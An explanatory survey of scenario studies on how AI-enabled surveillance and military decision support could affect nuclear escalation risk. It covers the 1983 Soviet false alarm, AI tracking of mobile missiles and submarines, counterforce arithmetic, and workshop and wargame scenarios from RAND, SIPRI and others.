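# AI-enabled surveillance and military control in scenario studies of nuclear war and other catastrophes

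## What the scenarios are about and how they are made

Scenario studies of global catastrophe are structured accounts of how a worldwide disaster could happen. Nuclear war was their main subject during the Cold War and is still the most common. Many now include artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to do work that used to need human judgement, such as spotting a missile launcher in a satellite picture or proposing a target. In this literature, "surveillance" and "military control" each have two meanings, and the kind of catastrophe a scenario describes depends on which meaning applies.

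The scenarios involve two kinds of surveillance. In the first, a state uses satellites, radar, sonar and other sensors to find and track an opponent's forces. These scenarios end in nuclear war, because a state that can find its rival's hidden missiles may be tempted to destroy them. In the second, a state monitors what a whole population does, says and plans, and the feared outcome is a repressive government that nobody can ever remove.

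In writing on nuclear risk, military control usually means machines taking part in command. They warn of attack, advise officers, pick targets or even decide to fire, and the result may be a war that no government wanted. Elsewhere the phrase means the power of particular people to make an army obey. Rulers have always needed soldiers willing to carry out their orders, but an army made up largely of machines would need far fewer, and a small group might use it to seize power. Better engineering would not solve both problems, because an AI system that never made a mistake and always followed orders would start fewer accidental wars but would also be well suited to a coup.

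### Deterrence and the three kinds of escalation

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A government will hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival if enough of the rival's weapons would survive to hit back. Strategists call that retaliation a second strike, and states protect their ability to carry it out by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. A counterforce attack targets the rival's nuclear weapons and command system rather than its cities. Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. It depends on leaders' beliefs as much as on their weapons, because leaders who think their missiles could not survive an attack have a reason to fire them early in a crisis, even if they are wrong.

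Warnings and orders pass through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define NC3 to include the warning, communication and weapon systems for ordering and executing nuclear strikes and preventing unauthorised ones, as well as the analysts, leaders and operators. So AI can affect NC3 by changing what those people see, even without touching a launch system.

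*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how ready countries keep their nuclear weapons for launch. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Chinese or Indian leaders would therefore have more time to discover that a warning was false.

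Nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional conflict crosses a threshold that one side regards as critical and ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Two of the three kinds that SIPRI distinguishes are deliberate and inadvertent escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government that is losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance. It is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 strategic bombers at Russian airfields, according to Wilfred Wan in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* (2025). The bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Wan argues that the outcome could have been catastrophic if Russian leaders had read the raid as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken those forces. The outcome was not catastrophic,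 so the raid shows only how inadvertent escalation could begin.

The remaining kind, accidental escalation, comes from mistaken or unauthorised action, such as a response to a false alarm. Maas and colleagues use "accidental" more narrowly, for a launch that nobody properly decided on, and count the use of weapons on incorrect information as inadvertent. If a leader believed a false alarm and ordered a launch, they would class it as inadvertent, while some other writers would call it accidental. They also add catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other by interfering with the NC3 of one of them.

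### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, and the officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, received a report of an American missile launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what had probably happened. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders 15 minutes at most to decide. The Soviet Union had added satellites to its warning system that year to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. One of them, Cosmos 1382, monitored the American missile fields from almost 32,000 kilometres up. Its designers had chosen a grazing viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, the sun and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana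 lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite, where it resembled rocket exhaust on the infrared sensors. The system reported one launch at first and eventually five.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He expected a real American attack to be massive, but the alarm showed only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and according to Physics Today, ground radar showed nothing unusual.

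A false alarm was especially risky that autumn. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use NATO's autumn exercises as cover for a first strike. Other papers from the archive suggest that some leaders exaggerated the fear, partly to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe.

The evidence doesn't establish that Petrov saved the world, as popular accounts claim. The satellite warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically, and several levels of command above Petrov's bunker still had to judge them. Soviet planners had also designed their forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so a confirmed alarm might have raised readiness without triggering a launch. Forden and colleagues call the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

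The technical lesson is firmer. The sensors detected real infrared light under conditions nobody had foreseen, and the system turned it into convincing evidence of an attack that was not happening. An idea about how wars begin, which was not in the satellite data, helped expose the error. SIPRI cites the case to argue that AI, at least for now, lacks this ability to doubt. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added an engineering remedy that did not depend on who was on shift, a backup satellite placed at a very different viewing angle so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

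### What each method can show

A written narrative follows one path from a believable starting point to a catastrophe, describing who decides what, and why. A good one shows that the path is coherent, meaning that no step contradicts another and nobody has to behave absurdly. This is useful where planners have assumed that a particular disaster cannot happen. A narrative is a poor guide to likelihood, however, because each added detail makes it more vivid but less probable. If a path has five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The catastrophe itself may be more likely than that, because other paths could also lead to it.

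Some scenarios have no characters or dates and describe only the mechanism, step by step. They are duller to read and easier to criticise, because a reader can dispute one step without disputing the rest.

In a wargame, people play leaders or commanders, receive news of a crisis and choose what to do, while umpires or fixed rules settle the results. Researchers can watch how players read an ambiguous move, or whether they trust a machine's advice. Suppose that players use nuclear weapons in three games out of ten. It would be wrong to conclude that the risk of nuclear war is 30 per cent. For a given type of crisis, the risk over a year is roughly

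P(nuclear use) = P(crisis) × P(nuclear use | crisis)

and the games bear only on the last term, which is the chance of nuclear use once the crisis has begun. Even there they describe those particular players, in a crisis that the designers wrote, with nothing real at stake.

Computer simulations work out what follows from their assumptions. They work best for physical effects, since there is no comparable physics for predicting what leaders would choose. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that a limited nuclear war would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by about 20 to 40 per cent in the first five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Soot from burning cities would cause these losses by blocking sunlight, though some scientists dispute the models.

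Other methods collect expert opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), on how AI changes existing dangers, grew out of a series of meetings. In a horizon scan, which is more formal, experts propose and score issues that others may have missed. Cremades (2026) summarises one that appeared in the journal *One Earth* in November 2026. AI integrated into nuclear weapons systems ranked first of 15 issues, "supercharged surveillance states" seventh, and autonomous weapons without adequate oversight fourteenth. The experts did this work in 2024 and were looking for emerging or neglected contributors to catastrophe, so the top-ranked issue is not necessarily the most likely cause. Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence of probability. When the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its 2026 risk report, 36 per cent expected a large-scale war within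 a year, which mainly shows how worried they were.

Researchers have tried to estimate the chance of nuclear war directly, by combining the historical rate of accidents and close calls with expert judgement about the remaining steps. Maas and colleagues stress that the results are extremely uncertain, because an all-out nuclear war has never happened and because strategy, targeting and large technical systems are hard to predict. Even the historical rate depends on judgement about which incidents count as close calls. Someone who thinks that only Petrov prevented a launch in September 1983 will count that false alarm as a near miss, while someone who gives more weight to the command levels above him will group it with the many other false alarms and arrive at a lower estimate.

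A scenario can still be useful without an estimate of its probability. SIPRI proposes using scenarios to plan hotlines and advance notifications between rivals, and to design training that teaches people who work with military AI to check its output against other sources. Both uses require knowing only that a path to catastrophe exists and where someone could interrupt it.

### How military AI came to count as a catastrophic risk

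Researchers on global catastrophic risk began studying military AI rather late. Their field has roots in alarm about nuclear weapons, but when they took up AI, they worried mostly that civilian developers might build future systems at least as capable as humans and lose control of them. They used military technology mainly as a source of analogies, for instance about whether arms control works. Maas and colleagues asked directly whether military AI that exists now, or soon will, could cause a global catastrophe.

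Studies differ on what counts as a catastrophe. An early and influential definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković clearly included events that kill ten million people and suggested that ten thousand deaths might be too few. Weapons can cause death tolls between those figures, so Maas and colleagues had to choose a threshold. They chose at least one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. Others set much higher thresholds. The *One Earth* scan used roughly a quarter of humanity, about two billion people, or severe disruption of systems such as food and government. A study in *The Lancet* concerned extinction. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) also discussed extinction, and described the likelihood of both dangers named in its title as low.

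Maas and colleagues tested two candidates against their threshold of one million deaths. One was a swarm of lethal autonomous weapons, drones that choose and attack people without a human decision. Anthony Aguirre had calculated that such drones might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compared this with an American B61 nuclear bomb, which costs an estimated $4.9 million without the aircraft. They also cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They concluded that swarms could devastate a city but would probably not kill a million people in the near term. The forecast has proved too low, given Ukraine's large-scale use of drones, and they conceded that attacks on that scale could become possible if all commercial drone factories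 switched to making weapons.

Their case for looking to nuclear weapons instead has held up better. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Arsenals that can cross the one-million line many times over are already there, so AI would not have to do any of the killing. It would only have to make their use more likely, and the chapter sets out six ways in which it might:

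- AI takes over launch or targeting decisions.
- It speeds up a conflict and hurries the people who decide.
- It fails in supporting systems, such as electricity grids, on which NC3 depends.
- It fills the information around leaders with falsehoods.
- It helps attackers break into NC3.
- It upsets strategic stability more broadly, for example by making submarines easier to track.

The scenarios are hypothetical, with no probabilities attached, and some are easier to believe than others. Automated launch is harder to believe because few governments showed any interest in it. Time pressure could arise even without a working system, since leaders may rush because they think the other side's machines are faster. The chapter contains almost nothing on the use of armies against their own populations, which the authors leave for further research.

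*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), a general survey of threats to humanity for the Global Challenges Foundation, has separate headings for climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. Military decision-making is the only AI danger the foundation chose to include.

Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, wrote that chapter, which centres on speed. Several armed forces already use decision-support systems, software that gathers information, assesses it or proposes options to a commander. These systems let one side act faster, rivals adopt them to keep up, and everyone has less time to notice a mistake. Garcia sees the most serious long-term risk in AI within NC3, where it could weaken confidence in a second strike, give hackers new ways in and make false alarms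 more likely. Garcia also makes the much stronger claim that AI is already making human judgement peripheral in war, but offers no measurements to support it.

In the same survey, Wan argues that the discussion of AI and nuclear weapons has focused too narrowly on NC3. Wan worries more about the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces, which increasingly depend on the same satellites and digital links, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Much of the policy response depends on who is right. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states, by SIPRI's count, have said that they will keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment partly addresses Garcia's concern, but it would not have prevented the drone attack on the Russian bombers.

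## Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Missile silos are fixed in place, and modern missiles are accurate enough to hit them. A second strike therefore depends mainly on mobile missiles, which Russia and China carry on trucks and all the large nuclear powers carry on submarines. AI might make these trucks and submarines easier to find.

### The RAND workshops

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, draws on three workshops held in May and June 2017 about how AI might affect that risk by 2040. Each had 15 to 19 participants, including nuclear-weapon specialists, AI researchers and government officials. In the first workshop, participants looked for uses of AI that nuclear states might want in four imagined crises, such as one in which China's arsenal had grown to match those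 of Russia and the United States. In the second, participants debated whether AI could track retaliatory forces well enough to target them. In the third, participants considered how to thwart an adversary who tried to do this, and suggested attacking the sensors and communication links rather than the AI.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought even an advanced AI would have too little data and could not see through decoys. "Alarmists" thought an algorithm that barely worked would be enough to frighten a rival into striking first or building more weapons. "Subversionists" expected opponents to trick the AI, which could reduce tensions because a state that trusts its own decoys has less reason to fear for its missiles. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could do the tracking, while a group that included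 a prominent expert on machine-made fake images disagreed.

Participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI created a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings would be most likely. But the opinions of a few dozen people in 2017 are weak evidence about 2040. The study's model of an attack on mobile launchers and its argument about fear are more useful because readers can check the steps.

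### Following a launcher on the road

A road-mobile launcher is a heavy truck carrying a long-range missile. To follow one, an attacker first needs sensors that cover the roads it might use. Camera satellites have become cheap, and their images are now sharp. The company Planet operates 21 that can photograph a given spot about six times a day and show details half a metre across. But they need daylight and fairly clear skies, and places on land have both only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, checked a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found only 64 hours in which satellites could have photographed all four.

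Radar works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar satellite combines echoes collected along its path to imitate a much larger antenna, producing a detailed picture of the ground. Another radar mode detects moving vehicles, because motion shifts the frequency of the echo. Cost used to be the main obstacle. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 large radar satellites would cost $66–95 billion over 20 years and image a given area at most 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE has since launched 18 small radar satellites that cost $5–10 million each. A small satellite covers roughly a hundredth of the area a large one would, so matching the 21 large ones might take about 2,000, but at ICEYE's prices those would cost only $10–20 billion to build. Fetter and Sankaran doubt much of this scenario, but they accept that hundreds or thousands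 of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage.

The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into a single track. Suppose that a radar satellite detects a truck leaving a missile garrison, and an hour later another satellite detects a truck 30 kilometres away. Software has to determine whether they are the same vehicle, using the road network, likely speeds and any radio signals from the area. The first truck may be a missile launcher that stopped in a tunnel, and the second an ordinary truck that drove out of the far end. AI could help a great deal with this task. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can digest. Even an imperfect track would help an attacker by shrinking the area to bombard.

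Image recognition then has to distinguish launchers from other vehicles on the road, which is hard because launchers are so rare. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that if software mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. Checking each candidate with a second sensor would reduce the number of false targets, as long as the same disguise did not fool both sensors.

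In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked from the outside exactly like a common semi-trailer truck. Even in the sharpest satellite picture, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones on Soviet highways. Recognition software can also fail when nothing is disguised. In a US Air Force test reported in 2021, a program trained on oblique views of a single missile was given views of several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90 per cent. Newer software recognises objects better, but developers cannot train it on disguises that an opponent keeps secret until a war.

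MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that scholars vastly underestimate how hard it is to track mobile missiles because they assume the operators will move them badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geolocating China's Unprecedented Missile Launch* describes how outside analysts worked out roughly where China had fired a road-mobile missile from on the island of Hainan in September 2024. They used navigational warnings, the missile's trajectory and photographs, including one that the Chinese military had released. But an attacker would need to locate every launcher at once, before any of them fired.

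### Searching the ocean

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves, so navies listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound carries far, the ocean distorts it, and growing commercial shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater.

The hope is again that AI could fuse data, combining faint traces from sonar, from magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and from radar satellites that pick up a submarine's wake. Fetter and Sankaran examined the physics of the last two. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10–20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Ordinary magnetic sensors work to a few hundred metres. Quantum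 sensors, which exploit the sensitivity of single atoms or tiny circuits, might extend this to a distance somewhere from a few kilometres to 10 kilometres.

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still have targets in Russia within range. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so covering the whole area continuously would take nearly four million sensors. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial or 100,000 underwater drones operating continuously.

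An attacker could wait at a strait or follow a submarine out of port instead of searching the whole ocean. The United States had success with this in the Cold War, partly because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. According to Fetter and Sankaran, following a submarine for weeks today would require a nuclear-powered drone, because nothing else has the speed and endurance. The submarine could also release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

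The search is easier if few submarines are at sea. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most countries keep only a fraction of their submarines on patrol in peacetime. Russia and China also keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so in a surprise attack the launchers would be fixed targets and any disguises would be irrelevant. A handful of submarines would still be enough to deter an attack, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

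### From a location to a disarming strike

After an attacker locates a mobile launcher, it can move before a warhead arrives. On open ground, the area it could reach grows with the square of the warhead's flight time, so tripling the flight time makes the area nine times as large. Geist and Lohn calculated that with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to be reasonably sure of destroying one launcher. Long-range missiles usually take 20 to 40 minutes. For these, Fetter and Sankaran estimate up to a dozen warheads per launcher if it has to stay on a single road, and several dozen if it can change roads or leave them. At three dozen each, 100 launchers would require 3,600 warheads, nearly the entire American stockpile of 3,700 reported by Asia Times.

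An attacker would need fewer warheads if it could send a missile new coordinates in flight, but the United States has avoided building this into its nuclear missiles for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Firing from close range would also reduce the number needed. Geist and Lohn found that one or two nuclear cruise missiles would then be enough, and that conventional weapons might work if they could arrive within a few minutes. However, the attacker would have to station forces near the launchers, where the defender would probably notice them.

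Israel hunted missile launchers on a large scale during Operation Rising Lion in June 2025. Iran's first two waves of retaliation consisted of 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves of only tens. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* attributes the drop to a methodical Israeli campaign against mobile launchers and storage sites. The campaign shows that a strong air force can wear down a mobile missile force. But Israel had days to do it, and Iran was still able to fire later waves, which would have meant failure against a nuclear power.

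Finding and hitting the mobile forces is only part of the task. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists four other things that an attacker must achieve at the same time:

- **Defeat launch on warning**, the practice of firing missiles before the incoming warheads land. A submarine close to the coast could fire on a flattened path and cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and give an order.
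- **Destroy every silo.** This requires nearly a direct hit on each.
- **Intercept whatever survives.** The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each missile would use them all up on 11 missiles, and each of those would still have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through (0.45⁴), even if every interceptor's chance were independent of the others.
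- **Overcome the nuclear taboo**, meaning leaders' reluctance to cause mass death with nuclear weapons.

Greater accuracy would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. A weapon that lands ten times closer to a silo needs only a thousandth of the explosive power to destroy it. Pimpale suggests that a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate 10,000 to 40,000 deaths, but only for attacks on American silos. They expect a full counterforce attack to kill several million, because destroying bomber bases and deep command posts would still require large warheads.

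### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, 5 survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who wanted to be 90 per cent sure of destroying them all would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

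The assumption of independence is probably wrong. All the attacker's sensors may rely on the same idea of what a launcher looks like, so one good decoy method could fool them all. Equally, a single breakthrough could expose every launcher. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the tracking works as planned and each launcher is destroyed with 99 per cent probability, and a 10 per cent chance that the defender has an unknown decoy method that cuts this to 59 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, but the attacker faces a 10 per cent chance of a strike that would be expected to leave about four in ten launchers intact.

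| Invented case | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% against each launcher, independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% against each, independent | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% against each, independent | 0.1 | 90% |
| 90% chance that tracking works (99% against each), 10% chance of an unknown decoy method (59% against each) | 5 | 33% |
| 95% chance that one breakthrough exposes every launcher, 5% chance that it exposes none | 5 | 95% |

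Three of the cases average 5 surviving launchers, yet the chance of a perfect strike ranges from 0.6 to 95 per cent. Linked outcomes also make the failures far worse. About 41 launchers survive one time in ten in the case with the unknown decoys, and all 100 survive one time in twenty in the last case. The attacker would need to know how likely those failures are, but cannot test this in peacetime because nobody can rehearse a strike on a rival's real forces. A defender can take advantage of this by hiding missiles in several unrelated ways, so that no single discovery exposes them all.

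Strategists also disagree about whether a strike must destroy every weapon to be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be of little value, because the remainder could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, the ability to destroy 95 per cent of an arsenal is well worth having, so a rival has more reason to worry about it.

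### Fear of a capability that may not exist

A tracking system can be too unreliable to use and still frighten a rival. If it tracks each launcher with 99 per cent reliability, an attacker faces a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives to fire back, and would probably not risk attacking. But the defender faces a better than one in three chance of being left with nothing to retaliate with, which few governments would accept. The defender also does not know the system's true reliability and, since the rival keeps its methods secret, may assume the worst. Geist and Lohn therefore argue that a nearly effective capability could be more dangerous than one that already works.

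Their main example is Russia. Around 2000, the Russian government expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn infer that it later began to fear that the United States would find the mobile missiles. It then invested in Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. The silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without a special defence system, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to fire Sarmat early. Russia also developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone. It took these steps although the United States had not shown that it could find Russia's mobile missiles.

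Similar worries can lead countries to opposite choices. Russia had come to think its road-mobile missiles were unsafe, but Peters (2024), in *It Is Time to Make the Next Generation of America's ICBMs Road-Mobile*, warned that technological breakthroughs could threaten American submarines and recommended road-mobile missiles for the United States.

Many of the defender's precautions have dangers of their own. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, communicating with them less and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch, each of which makes accidents more likely. A policy of launching on warning also leaves less time to recognise a false alarm like the one in 1983.

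### Would a large AI lead break deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. They expect each advance in tracking to provoke a countermeasure, and many countermeasures are cheap. A state without the best AI can still hang netting over a road, build decoy trucks or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An attacker would have to succeed against every type of weapon at once, and a president would have to risk the country on software that nobody could test. Fetter and Sankaran also conclude that a technologically mature and determined state can offset threats to its nuclear forces. James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

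Pimpale disagrees, mainly on the grounds that a disarming strike was always physically possible but far too expensive. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the arms race. By the mid-2030s, AI might do most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware. If only one country had such AI, its interceptors might cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. That country could afford to cover the Earth with radar satellites, add laser satellites that detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

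Pimpale's figures only partly support a tenfold fall in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28–48 per cent of spending and administration another 21–22 per cent. The remaining 31–51 per cent pays for building and launching the hardware. If AI made research, development and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that research and administration also make components expensive. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The fall in the price of radar satellites shows that large savings are possible in space hardware, but it is much less certain that they would extend to a whole missile defence system.

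Both sides agree that defenders would respond, but they disagree about whether AI progress would give the leading country usable weapons faster than its rival could adapt. Winter-Levy calls the relative speed of weapons development and adaptation the critical question, and concedes that very rapid AI progress could create dangerous periods. Pimpale thinks the country with better AI would answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next, and estimates that it could break out in two to five years once its lead was large enough.

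The answer may differ between parts of the strike. Better software for analysing existing satellite data could arrive suddenly, and a rival might never notice. But defenders can build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly, as Pimpale accepts, and they can send more submarines to sea. Tens of thousands of interceptors would take years to launch, and everyone would see the launches. So a fast, secret advance would probably give the attacker only part of what it needs, and the defender would have a long warning of the rest. This supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view, but only if the defender reacts in time. The Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter, even though its deterrent was at risk. A defender that could not keep up might try to sabotage the rival's AI.

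### The same picture can verify a treaty or supply a target

Arms control also depends on surveillance. Frequent satellite pictures make it easier to count a rival's weapons, check that the rival is keeping an agreement and rule out a surprise. AI could do much of the checking, and one group at the RAND workshops proposed an AI system that would monitor compliance and judge violations without human input.

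A treaty inspector and a targeting officer can use the same picture of a mobile missile launcher, but the officer needs it much sooner. An inspector checking a limit of 100 launchers needs a reliable count, which can be several weeks old, and does not have to know where any launcher is today. The officer needs the current position of every launcher, updated within minutes. States could therefore share totals or delayed pictures without giving away targets. But a satellite network that could detect extra launchers hidden among ordinary trucks could probably find many of the permitted ones too. If its owner began analysing the pictures within minutes instead of weeks, other countries might not be able to tell.

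In a crisis, surveillance can reassure a country and reveal targets for a first strike at the same time. A live picture of a rival's launchers parked in their garrisons suggests that no attack is coming, but it also shows where a single strike could destroy them. If the launchers start to leave, the rival may only be protecting them, but the move can look like preparation for an attack. A country considering a first strike would also see that its chance is about to pass. Fetter and Sankaran warn that being able to detect such preparations could itself create an incentive to strike early.

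Geist and Lohn think that better intelligence could reduce the danger if all sides had equal access to it, had peaceful intentions and had good reason to trust the system. A state with worse surveillance than its rival would probably feel more exposed. They also suggest an agreement that would not limit satellites but would require states to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Longer flight times would give the launchers more time to move, and inspectors could check the distances. Pimpale considers caps on satellites, interceptors or military computing power, but doubts that the country ahead in AI would sign, since it would give up an advantage and only its rival would benefit.

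## AI in nuclear warning and crisis advice

A country that fears losing its missiles in an attack may decide to launch them on warning. Its leaders then depend on a warning system to determine within minutes whether an attack is under way. Software combines satellite and radar readings, operators judge whether the result is credible, and senior officers brief the head of government on what has happened and the options. AI could be used in any of these steps without controlling any missiles.

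### Three accounts of how people lose control

*Artificial Escalation* is a 2023 short film by Space Film & VFX for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. It is set in 2032, when the United States and China are still rivals and both use AI throughout their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to give commanders better intelligence and more time. Events escalate out of control and end in catastrophe. People formally take part in the decisions, but in practice they defer to the AI. *'Artificial Escalation'*, an essay presenting the film in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls this the most realistic way for humans to lose control, because they give it up willingly and believe they still have it.

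The essay compares the danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading algorithms drove share prices down within an hour. Two systems that each passed their tests could likewise push each other to extremes once they interact. But the trading algorithms could buy and sell on their own, while the officers in the film have to approve what the machines propose. The comparison works only if their approval is a formality, so the plot depends on the claim that officers defer to the machines.

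*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, contains four scenarios set about five years ahead. The institute wrote them for an April 2025 workshop in Washington with more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives. The scenarios differ in how far AI has entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and whether states have agreed on rules for it.

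| Future | AI in NC3 | Rules | Where human control weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive | All nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel sign a declaration; AI may not change or recommend nuclear target lists | A crisis moves too fast for people to check the machine's cues |
| AI Arms Race | Extensive | None | Software updates nuclear target lists in real time, under oversight that is mostly nominal |
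| Human-Controlled Stability | Support work such as logistics and maintenance | Public pledges and reporting, which are hard to verify | AI creeps into intelligence filtering or cyber defence without anyone grasping the consequences |
| Asymmetric Instability | Little in the United States and China, much in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | None that anyone can enforce | A hastily built system in one of the less cautious states raises a false alarm |

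In the AI Arms Race scenario, if one state's software misjudges a situation or is deceived, it sets off reactions on the other side before people can intervene. In Asymmetric Instability, cautious powers must also either accept a disadvantage or copy behaviour they consider reckless. The two calmer scenarios come about partly because near misses frightened governments into restraint.

The AI Stability Zone and the AI Arms Race contain similar amounts of AI and differ mainly in their rules. The designers assumed that the rules would make the difference, so the exercise can't show that they would. The organisers also asked participants not to "fight the scenario". The futures are most useful for locating weak points, and even the most restrained future has one.

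SIPRI's 2025 analysis describes a general chain of events rather than a story, and it deliberately concentrates on AI outside nuclear systems. The chain begins with decision-support software in a conventional conflict. Intelligence staffs pass the software's output up to leaders, who come to see the enemy as more threatening than it is. The leaders also have less time to reconsider because the fighting has sped up. If their missiles are ready to launch on warning, a misjudgement can become a nuclear attack within minutes.

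Human control fails early in this chain, while analysts and officers are gathering and interpreting information. A person still makes the final decision, but without the information needed to make it well. SIPRI considers the prediction of intentions especially risky. Software can use physical laws to calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but no such laws connect a troop movement to the purpose of the general who ordered it.

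SIPRI's scenario requires the fewest assumptions of the three, since armed forces already use AI in conventional war. It is also the hardest to prevent. A complete ban on AI in NC3 would prevent the events of the film, but not the chain of events that SIPRI describes.

### Less time to decide

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology, puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Boost-glide weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes. A rocket launches them, and they glide towards the target, using AI-assisted navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. Infrared satellites could still detect the rocket, so leaders might keep some of the earlier warning, but they would lose much of the time in which radar could confirm it.

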